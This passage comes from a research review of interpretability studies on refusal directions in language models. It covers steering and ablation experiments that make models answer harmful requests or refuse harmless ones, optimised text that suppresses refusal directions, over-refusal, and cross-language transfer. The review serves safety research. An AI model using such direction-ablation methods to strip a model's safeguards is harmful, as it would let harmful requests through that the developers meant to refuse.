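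### A shared core and different styles

To see what the 11 vectors have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each kind, they ranked the 16,384 features in a Gemma autoencoder by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 features from each list. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and the researchers describe these as a reusable core of refusal features. The remaining features appeared in only some of the lists.

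This core may be smaller than it appears. An autoencoder activates few of its features on any one prompt, so a list of 1,000 features drawn from small sets of prompts could include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Measuring the overlap between much shorter lists would be a stricter test.

The steering results with these features are more convincing. Averaging the directions of ten top features for each kind gave vectors that also induced refusal. They made Gemma refuse 65 to 100% of harmless prompts, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

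The vectors differ more clearly in how they make a model refuse. When Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the humanizing vector made it reply that an AI isn't capable of stealing. The incomplete vector made it say that it didn't understand, and the general-safety vector made it call theft illegal and immoral. They had a language model classify the reasons given in 25 steered replies for each vector. In Gemma, every refusal produced with the humanizing and unsupported vectors cited the model's limitations, while refusals produced with each of the seven safety-related vectors mainly cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where refusals produced with the humanizing vector also cited safety most often.

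The subject of the prompts doesn't fully explain these styles. Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts to keep their topics but ask for something the model couldn't do. A vector from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect, possibly because a model that recognises a harmful request will cite harm however the request is phrased.

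### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without computing a difference between prompts. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that most reduces a chosen error. The error had three parts:

loss = λ₁ L(ablation) + λ₂ L(addition) + λ₃ L(retain)

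The first part is low if the model answers harmful requests when the vector is ablated, the second if it refuses harmless requests when the vector is added, and the third if ablation leaves its replies to harmless requests unchanged. The weights λ set how much each part counts.

When ablated, the resulting directions removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vector did. They also induced refusal more effectively and had milder side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8.0 points, while ablating the new direction lowered it by 4.4. The difference in means is therefore not the only refusal direction, and it may not be the best.

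Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. They looked for several basis vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination of them with no negative weights also controls refusal:

r = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_N b_N, with every w ≥ 0

They call such a region a concept cone. With three basis vectors, it resembles the corner of a room. The basis vectors are the three edges, and the cone contains every direction that points into the room. The weights cannot be negative because −b₁ would push the model away from refusal.

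They trained each cone by applying the same loss to its basis vectors and to random directions between them. They then sampled 256 directions from the cone and tested each one by ablating it separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. Larger models may have room for more refusal directions because their residual streams are wider.

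A cone contains infinitely many directions, but the model doesn't necessarily have many mechanisms for refusal. Cones also fit poorly with the idea that these mechanisms are independent backups. If b₁ and b₂ were backups for each other, ablating b₁ would leave b₂ to cause the refusal, but ablating either one suppresses it. The model might need both signals before it refuses, or ablating one might weaken the other.

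### Orthogonal but not independent

Ablating one direction can weaken another even if the two are orthogonal. Removing the component along a direction v leaves the component along an orthogonal direction r unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute new values from the altered activation, so the component along r can be smaller in those layers.

Suppose an activation has a component of 6 along direction v and 2 along direction r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. Normally the r component rises to 5. If a researcher ablates v before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the r component stays at 2. Ablating v therefore leaves the r component 3 lower than it would have been, without changing it directly.

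Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means vector and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They searched for such directions by adding a penalty for changes in this similarity.

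Several directions removed refusals despite being nearly independent of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. Each removed more refusals than a random direction, though those found later were progressively weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together removed more refusals with each direction added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. By contrast, ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers worked no better than ablating one.

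These results are the best evidence that refusal doesn't depend on the difference-in-means direction alone, because refusals disappeared while that direction remained about as strong as before. They don't show that the model normally uses the other directions to refuse, since gradient descent could have found directions that make answering more likely for unrelated reasons. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised strings of characters that suppressed one of these directions when added to a prompt. This shows that text can affect the direction, but ordinary prompts may not. They acknowledge that they trained all their directions on the same target replies, produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector. This may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

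### Over-refusal depends on the task

Mistaken refusals, or over-refusals, may have a different structure from justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. The over-refusals in the study came from legitimate tasks applied to sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?".

Steering away from the ordinary refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered every benign prompt in the comparison. Maskey and colleagues take this as confirmation that one direction controls harmful refusals, although the model continued to refuse a fifth of the harmful requests. The removal may have been less complete than in 2024 because they chose the layer where the direction best separated refused prompts from answered ones, rather than the layer where ablation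 worked best.

The same intervention reduced over-refusals less than it reduced justified refusals. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction, and over-refusal directions varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and over-refused prompts were grouped with answered prompts for the same task rather than with harmful ones. Steering with a separate vector for each task eliminated the over-refusals and preserved more of the justified refusals.

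Joad and colleagues found an even larger separation in Gemma. Directions that contrast harmless prompts the model refused with harmless prompts it answered had an average similarity of only about 0.1 with the main refusal direction.

Maskey and colleagues also argue that over-refusal occupies more dimensions, because it took more principal components to describe 80% of the variation in activations among over-refused prompts than among harmful ones. But prompts from several tasks would produce more varied activations however the model responded to them. The low similarity can be partly explained by the choice of prompts, since the ordinary vector contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones and so includes perceived harm, whereas both sides of the over-refusal contrast are harmless. The success of task-specific steering is stronger evidence because it shows that the difference affects behaviour.

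### Ambiguity, ignorance and safety

A model may also decline because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa compared these cases with safety refusals, mainly in the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in what should make the model decline:

| Reason to decline | Model should decline | Model should answer |
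|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Ignorance | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (fictional) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Safety | Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | Write a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

Adding a vector from 64 such pairs could make the model decline more often, and subtracting it could make the model decline less often, for all three reasons. Vectors from unmatched prompts had consistently smaller effects. Unmatched prompts can add irrelevant content to a vector. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also reports this problem with the difference in means for "don't know" refusals, which picked up the topics of the questions.

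The most effective vectors for the three reasons for refusing were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19. Yet steering for one reason often affected refusals for another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety vector, the model invented an actress for a film character who doesn't exist. Without steering, it had responded that it didn't know the character.

A small overlap between the vectors could be enough for steering along one to affect abstention for other reasons. At the steering strength of 16 used in the experiments, steering along one vector would move the activations by about 3 along another with a cosine similarity of 0.19. This estimate is rough because the vectors came from slightly different layers, but some of them had noticeable effects even at low strengths. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, however, because cosine similarity is symmetric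 and the effects weren't. The safety and ignorance vectors each affected abstention for both of the other reasons, while the ambiguity vector affected ignorance but not safety. Safety refusals may be harder to shift, as the unsteered model declined every harmful request in the test.

### Many inputs, one bottleneck

Defenders of the single direction can accept nearly all of these findings. A model may have many ways of recognising that it should decline, each with its own direction, that all feed into one later step that produces the refusal. Adding different vectors would then have similar effects because each activates that step, but the model would still give different reasons for refusing. The finding that quite different refusal vectors act through largely the same circuits fits this view.

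*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct support for a shared direction. It uses 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set contains one prompt that should be refused for lack of knowledge, one that should be refused for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, far higher than in the November study.

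Son and colleagues conclude that a model determines whether to refuse before it determines the reason. The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals are most similar a quarter to halfway through the network, and the parts specific to each become distinct only in the last layers. The overlap is also uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

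Matching the prompts closely may have made the two kinds of refusal look more alike than they usually are. Many of the prompts concern sensitive subjects, such as how to find somebody's phone number, and a model might decline to look up a fictional person partly for privacy reasons. A matched set derived from XSTest gave similar results, which makes it less likely that this explains all of the overlap.

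There is also evidence that the refusal direction is the same across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) applied the 2024 method to harmful and harmless prompts in each language, and Maskey and colleagues cite it as showing that the directions are parallel. But this evidence covers refusals given for the same reason in different languages, so it doesn't help explain refusals given for different reasons.

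The independent directions found by gradient descent are the hardest result to reconcile with the view that a single direction controls refusal. Ablating them removed refusals without weakening the 2024 difference-in-means direction, so that direction can't be a bottleneck that fully determines whether the model refuses. Defenders of the view could reply that the bottleneck comes later, where the model combines several signals. That is possible, but they would have to give up the claim that the 2024 direction is the bottleneck.

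Son and colleagues added their vectors but didn't ablate the shared component, so they can't tell whether refusals need it. Researchers could test this by ablating a candidate bottleneck at every layer while adding each of the 11 vectors from Joad and colleagues at an early layer. If every refusal depends on the bottleneck, none of the vectors should still make the model refuse. If one did, such as the humanizing vector, it would have to be causing refusal by another route.

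## Does the direction come from pretraining or from refusal training?

The refusal direction seems to come partly from pretraining and partly from refusal training. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, it learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and sometimes develops a weak tendency to refuse. Refusal training strengthens that tendency and changes which direction controls it. It may also affect how much refusal a single ablation can remove.

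### The same contrast before and after fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or makes use of something already in the base model, which has only gone through pretraining. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of four chat models and the base model it was fine-tuned from. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction.

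In the base models, much as in the chat models, similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues infer that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it. The comparison makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models still use roughly the same coordinates.

This shows that both models represent the prompts similarly, but not that both use the representation to refuse. Representing that a passage is about making a bomb helps a text predictor determine which words are likely to come next. Any such difference between the two sets of prompts could show up along the chat model's direction, whether or not it leads to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues also took the activations at a newline right after the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues later found that models represent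 harm rather than refusal.

To find out whether the two models share a mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the base model and see whether its refusals change. Arditi and colleagues didn't try this, and they assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests at all.

### Base models that refuse

Base models also refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. A base model only continues text, so they put each request into a dialogue in which an assistant speaks next. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%.

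The researchers then computed refusal vectors from both the base and the chat models, using 32 pairs of instructions, and applied them to the base models. Adding either kind of vector raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88% and also made the base models refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. These results are much better evidence for a shared mechanism than similar activations, because they show the base model's later layers already respond to the chat model's vector by refusing.

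In LLaMA 1, by contrast, fine-tuning seems to have added a different way of refusing instead of strengthening the old one. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, included long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own vector often produced an "incompetent refusal", Kissane and colleagues' term for a claim not to understand or not to be able to help. Ablation failed to remove the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, ablation worked with Vicuna's own vector but not with the base model's.

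### Where a base model could learn to refuse

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are newer than ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals. If it does, these base models learned partly from the results of another developer's refusal training, and their own refusals are weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* questioned whether such models are base models in the usual sense. They quoted the technical report for Qwen 2 (the successor to Qwen 1.5), which describes adding instruction data and model-written text to pretraining. Gemma 2's report describes filtering the pretraining data for safety.

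LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused. So did Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public dataset, though it refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt included Vicuna's introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, we can't tell how much of this increase was a response to harm.

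One of the researchers suggested that phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online. A commenter suggested instead that a text predictor predicts that an "assistant" will refuse a criminal request, and would predict that a "henchman" is less likely to refuse. Either would explain why a base model's refusal rate depends so heavily on the prompt.

### Vectors that transfer only one way

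Kissane and colleagues mostly moved vectors from chat models into base models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tried the opposite. They computed refusal vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta's Instruct version of it, and from a separate version fine-tuned on a public dataset called Tulu 3. They then used all three to steer the Instruct model:

| Source of the vector | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
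|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's vector had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with both fine-tuned models' vectors was very low. Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion about transfer with Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models Kissane and colleagues had used.

Fine-tuning changed the refusal direction but left the truthfulness direction mostly intact, so it is unlikely to have scrambled the activations in general. Du and colleagues also computed a vector that separates true statements from false ones. The base model's version steered the fine-tuned models' true-or-false answers almost exactly as well as the fine-tuned models' own versions did.

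The low similarity may partly reflect how Du and colleagues chose the vectors. They searched every layer and position in each model for the most effective candidate, but the base model had few effective ones. It refused only 21% of harmful requests before any intervention, and ablating its best vector lowered this only to 17%.

It may seem contradictory that the chat model's vector works in the base model but not the reverse. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that u is the direction that later layers use to produce a refusal, and v is another difference between harmful and harmless prompts, such as their topics. Harmless prompts average (0, 0) along u and v in both models. Harmful prompts average (2, 10) in the base model and (10, 2) in the chat model, because fine-tuning has strengthened u. These averages are also the two models' difference-in-means vectors, and their cosine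 similarity is 0.38. Steering then has these effects along u:

| Source of the vector | Model steered | Harmless prompt after addition | Harmful prompt after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 10 | 0 |
| Chat | Base | 10 | −1.8 |
| Base | Chat | 2 | 9.2 |

The chat model's vector points mostly along u, so it can induce and remove refusal in either model. The base model's vector points mostly along v, so it does little in the chat model. The example also reproduces Arditi and colleagues' result. In the base model, harmful prompts lie about 4 units further along the chat model's direction than harmless ones, and half of that distance comes from v, which has nothing to do with refusing.

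The Tulu 3 vector comes from different training data, but it induced refusal in Meta's model almost as well as the model's own vector did. It could also remove much of the model's refusal. The two separate rounds of fine-tuning evidently produced overlapping directions. This could happen if both built on the same weak component of the base model, or if both taught the model to refuse in similar words.

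### Changing the training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* tests the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first method trains the model to imitate good replies, the second trains it to imitate replies that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and the third, ORPO, uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

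Each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Differences in prompts can't explain this pattern, because plain imitation and training with reasoning used the same prompts, while ORPO used a smaller set.

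The same experiments suggest that pretraining also contributes. In almost all of the fine-tuned models, copying activations between harmful and harmless prompts already affected refusal at the first layer. The researchers take this as a sign that the models learned concepts of harm during pretraining.

### Stable rank

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that refusal ends up concentrated in so few dimensions because the refusals in training data tend to begin with the same word.

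The argument relies on a measure called stable rank. Take the activations on a set of harmful prompts, measure each from the average harmless activation, and stack them as the rows of a matrix M. Its stable rank is:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Each σ² value is the amount of the rows' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the largest. If the total is 100 and 80 of it lies along one direction, the stable rank is 100/80 = 1.25, and ablating that direction removes 80% of the total. If the total is spread evenly over four directions, the stable rank is 4, and ablating one of them removes 25%.

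The opening words of refusals have a stable rank too. Give every refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. The stable rank is then the number of refusals divided by the count of the commonest opening:

| First tokens of eight refusals | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| "I" eight times | 8/8 = 1 |
| "I" four times, "Sorry" twice, "As" twice | 8/4 = 2 |
| "I", "Sorry", "As" and "No" twice each | 8/2 = 4 |

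These openings matter because of how training works. When a model learns to begin a reply with token t, the training signal pushes its last-layer activation in this direction:

w(t) − Σ p(k) w(k)

Here w(k) is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p(k) is the probability it currently gives to k. If every refusal starts with "I", every push contains the same w("I"), so the changes add up along one direction. Varied openings should spread the changes over more directions, unless the second term and the earlier layers cancel the difference.

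### Training with more varied refusals

Labunets tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public checkpoints from several stages of its training. The base version refused almost none of 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its difference-in-means vector had a negligible effect. After the first round of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation reduced refusals. The vectors from that stage onward closely matched the final model's, although ablation removed more refusals in the later versions.

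Labunets then measured how one tiny training step changed the final model's activations. Steps toward refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps toward harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. Both the changes and the activations on harmful prompts had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, far below the maximum of 60. In a middle layer, the main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. These steps show how further training would affect the finished model, which may differ from how its original training affected it.

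The most direct test was a fine-tuning experiment in which Labunets trained separate copies of the chat model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry prompts. The refusals used to train each copy began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each equally often. To keep the comparison fair, Labunets used the first checkpoint at which each copy refused at least 60% of the prompts.

More varied openings gave a higher stable rank and made ablation less effective. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 prompts.

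An earlier comparison without fine-tuning gave weaker support. Labunets sorted harmful prompts into groups of 80 with more or less varied refusal openings. Ablation removed slightly fewer refusals in the groups with a higher stable rank, but those groups also contained different prompts, which could explain such a small difference.

Even the fine-tuning result is narrow, because it comes from one small model that could already refuse, and Labunets ablated only one vector at a time. Varied training may have made refusal harder to remove, or it may only have moved part of it into directions that a second or third ablation would remove. Ablation also worked best just after the model had learned to refuse, and less well with further training, in both copies that Labunets tracked over time (one with 8 openings and one with 16).

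*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) offers further evidence that training can spread refusal over several directions. Three models trained with its method each had four to six directions that, when added individually, could make the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. Only two or three per model could make it refuse more than 90%. Because these tests added directions, they don't show how many a researcher would have to ablate to stop the model from refusing.

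### One direction in many languages

If refusal training only taught a model to produce certain words, its refusal direction might differ between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested this in 14 languages, including English, Arabic, Chinese, German, Korean, Thai and Yoruba, with chat models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers machine-translated the same prompts into every language and tested ablation on 572 harmful requests in each.

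Ablating a vector computed from English prompts greatly increased harmful answers in every language tested. Ablating vectors from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, which the researchers tried in three models, raised the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in nearly every language. Adding vectors from English, German or Thai prompts lowered the share to near zero in most languages. Vectors from different languages were roughly parallel at the layer where the researchers extracted them.

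Yoruba was the main exception, because the models often failed to refuse in it even without steering. Gemma 2 9B answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Ablating the English vector raised this rate to 87%, and adding the vector lowered it to 28%, whereas in most other languages adding it lowered the rate to zero.

The researchers attribute failures like this to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares how close each activation is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, English had by far the highest score of the five languages they measured:

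| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered, without steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

But the score doesn't predict which languages are unsafe. German had the weakest separation and nearly the best refusal rate, while Yoruba had the second-best separation and by far the worst refusal rate. The researchers point out that a language can score fairly well because its harmful prompts form a compact group, even if that group lies close to the harmless one. So the groups' positions along the refusal direction may matter more than how distinct they are.

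### What refusal training can and can't have created

The refusal direction transfers across languages, which limits how much the choice of opening words can explain it. Refusals in Thai and German begin with different tokens, and the researchers had to identify a separate set for each language. If the direction only reflected those tokens, the vectors for different languages shouldn't be nearly parallel. Labunets' explanation can still hold if vectors that promote different opening words are similar in the middle layers, for example because those layers represent meaning in much the same way in every language.

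Pretraining is a likely source of such a shared representation, since most of a model's language learning happens then. But the experiments across languages used only chat models, so multilingual refusal training could instead have aligned the directions.

In Qwen and Gemma, the base models already refused and already responded to the chat models' vectors, so training can't have created refusal from nothing. Training must also have changed the direction, because the base models' own vectors barely worked in the chat models. The evidence fits the idea that training strengthens a component that is minor in the base model until it dominates. How dominant it becomes may depend on the training method and on how varied the refusals are. The LLaMA 1 results suggest that some models also learn a new way of refusing.

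OLMo's public checkpoints would allow a sharper test. Labunets ablated the base model's own vector. Adding the final model's vector to the base model instead would show whether the base model's later layers could turn that vector into a refusal before any refusal training. Repeating the experiment with varied openings from the base model, rather than from a finished chat model, would show how much of the concentration comes from repetitive refusals and how much was there from the start.

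## How much can steering show about where refusal is represented?

Steering shows that a vector can act on a model's later layers to make the model refuse or answer. By itself, it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction without steering, and it shows even less about whether refusal is located in one place. Better controls can provide some of the missing evidence, but much of the research on this problem concerns other behaviours, such as truthfulness and grammar.

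### Information, use and location

If a vector switches refusal on and off, a researcher might want to conclude any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction carries information about refusal | A prompt's position along the direction predicts whether the model will refuse, and does so better than the prompt's wording alone |
| The model normally uses the direction | Changing the position by amounts that occur naturally changes refusal as predicted |
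| Refusal is located there | Changes there control refusal, and comparable changes elsewhere don't |

It is easy to overestimate how much information a direction carries, because the wording of a prompt may already predict refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured this for factual questions that the models couldn't answer. Qwen3 1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year, so a classifier given only the question could predict many refusals. A classifier given the activations beat the best text-only one by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where the difference could be noise. The usual sets of harmful and harmless prompts probably have the same weakness, since a list of dangerous words would separate many of them.

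A direction can also carry information without having the expected effect. In the same Qwen model, a sparse autoencoder feature for apologies was active on 97% of refusals. Pushing the activations along its direction made no reply open with an apology, even at strengths where another feature reliably changed the opening.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) studied truthfulness, which earlier work had traced to particular attention heads. It sampled 24 single heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each. Five of them controlled truthfulness as effectively as the heads identified earlier, although a classifier couldn't read truthfulness well from any of them. If several unrelated places give equally good control, success at one of them can't show that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a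 successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

Wang and colleagues could control safety refusals about equally well with several distinct directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that removed refusal almost independently of one another. The model could still use any one of these directions, but the results count against calling one of them the location of refusal.

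### Different vectors with the same effect

Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose the later layers ignore a certain vector n. Adding r + n then has the same effect as adding r. If n is at right angles to r and equally long, the cosine similarity between r and r + n is 0.71, and if n is twice as long, it is 0.45. A researcher who looked only at replies couldn't tell which of these vectors represents refusal.

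*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that quite different vectors changed behaviour in equivalent ways, in two models and for five traits. Although the vectors work, the paper concludes that a change in behaviour alone doesn't justify claiming that a vector represents a particular concept.

Ablation narrows down the candidate directions more than addition does, because ablating a vector only partly aligned with r leaves some of the refusal signal in place. A direction that induces refusal when added and removes it when ablated is therefore a better candidate than one that only induces it, though more than one direction may pass both tests.

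### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering may also put a model into states that it never enters on its own. Its later layers could then produce refusals through a mechanism unrelated to the usual one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common interventions, including one based on mean differences, move activations away from those that real inputs produce.

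Keeping the push to a natural size doesn't fully prevent this. In one of their examples, the natural activations fill a circle. If its radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Similarly, adding a refusal vector to a question about yoga could give the question a refusal component that is normal only for requests about bombs.

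Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. Which departures matter depends on the claim. A developer who only wants the model to refuse may not care which pathway produces the refusal. But a hidden pathway would undermine the claim that the model normally refuses by using r.

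To find out whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes:

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the activation, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on the ordinary test prompts. If u · x is at most 10 on those prompts and b is 11, the unit outputs 0 on all of them. If an intervention raises u · x to 20, the unit outputs 9.

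Liu and Chen then intervened on the models' choice between singular and plural verbs, and between "he" and "she". They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If an intervention no longer worked, its earlier success had come through the wrong mechanism.

Measuring how far an intervention moved activations from natural ones was a poor way to detect these false successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance in every model because the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

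Directions found by optimisation were especially prone to the problem. Liu and Chen trained a direction on a model with planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100% of the direction's successes on the pronoun task. This is a reason to be cautious about refusal directions found by gradient descent, such as those in concept cones. A difference-in-means vector should be less prone to the problem, because it comes from averaging rather than from a search for whatever changes the output.

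In unmodified models, hidden pathways seem rare when an intervention can use the normal route, at least for grammar and pronouns. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons going outside their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% in one test on verbs, where Liu and Chen had kept the search from using the directions most likely to carry the relevant information. But the check mainly tests single neurons, and it often missed planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was unusual.

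### Random vectors as a control

Random or unrelated directions can also weaken refusal. A refusal vector's effect is therefore weak evidence of where refusal is represented until researchers compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens.

The comparison should also account for selection, because Arditi and colleagues chose each vector from many candidates based on its effects. A fair control would draw the same number of random vectors, choose the best by the same scores, and test it on the same new prompts. Comparing one random vector with the best of several hundred candidates overstates how unusual the refusal vector is.

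In studies that include random controls, refusal vectors usually steer refusal much better than random vectors do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* took questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered wrongly and pushed the model toward refusing them. A refusal vector about 0.3 times as long as the activation made the model refuse 30% of them, while two random vectors of the same length made it refuse 3 to 7%. At about 0.9 times the activation's length, the refusal vector's rate rose to 40%, but this is weaker evidence about where refusal is represented because the random vectors' rates reached as much as 20%.

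The study steered Qwen with three random vectors and one computed after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. None of the four had an effect when the push was shorter than the activation. With a longer push, one of the random vectors removed some of the model's refusals.

A vector computed from activations with shuffled labels is often a stricter control than a random vector. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector points mostly along directions in which they hardly vary. The shuffled-label vector is more likely to point along directions in which they do vary, but it contains no systematic difference between refusals and answers.

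Steering with a random direction, as a control, sometimes has an effect too. In Kompella and Mahajan's test of a harm direction, a random direction changed some of the replies, though far fewer than the harm direction did.

A control provides evidence only about the conditions in which researchers ran it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) steered models that answer questions about images, using seven sets of instructions. It tested random and shuffled-label vectors under only two of these sets, and it claims that the effect is specific to the refusal vector only for those two sets and the particular control vectors it drew. The refusal vector usually increased refusals, but it also made the models answer some questions they had refused without steering.

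### Does similarity to the refusal direction predict anything?

If refusal depended only on position along r, the effect of adding some other vector should depend largely on its cosine similarity to r.

Vectors for unrelated traits offer a good test because nobody selected them for their effect on refusal. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as using analogies, showing empathy and being strict about refusals, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each. In each of three models, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. They steered with these vectors at several strengths, and another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

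A vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal. The correlations were −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02, whereas a useful predictor would have had a clearly positive correlation. In a further analysis, the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19, so the data are consistent with a weak positive relationship but not a strong one.

Similarity predicted side effects poorly for other behaviours too. Across all pairs of behaviours, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

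Disturbing the model does not by itself explain these side effects. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while a random vector at 7.5 times the usual strength moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. But this control was small and used a single random seed.

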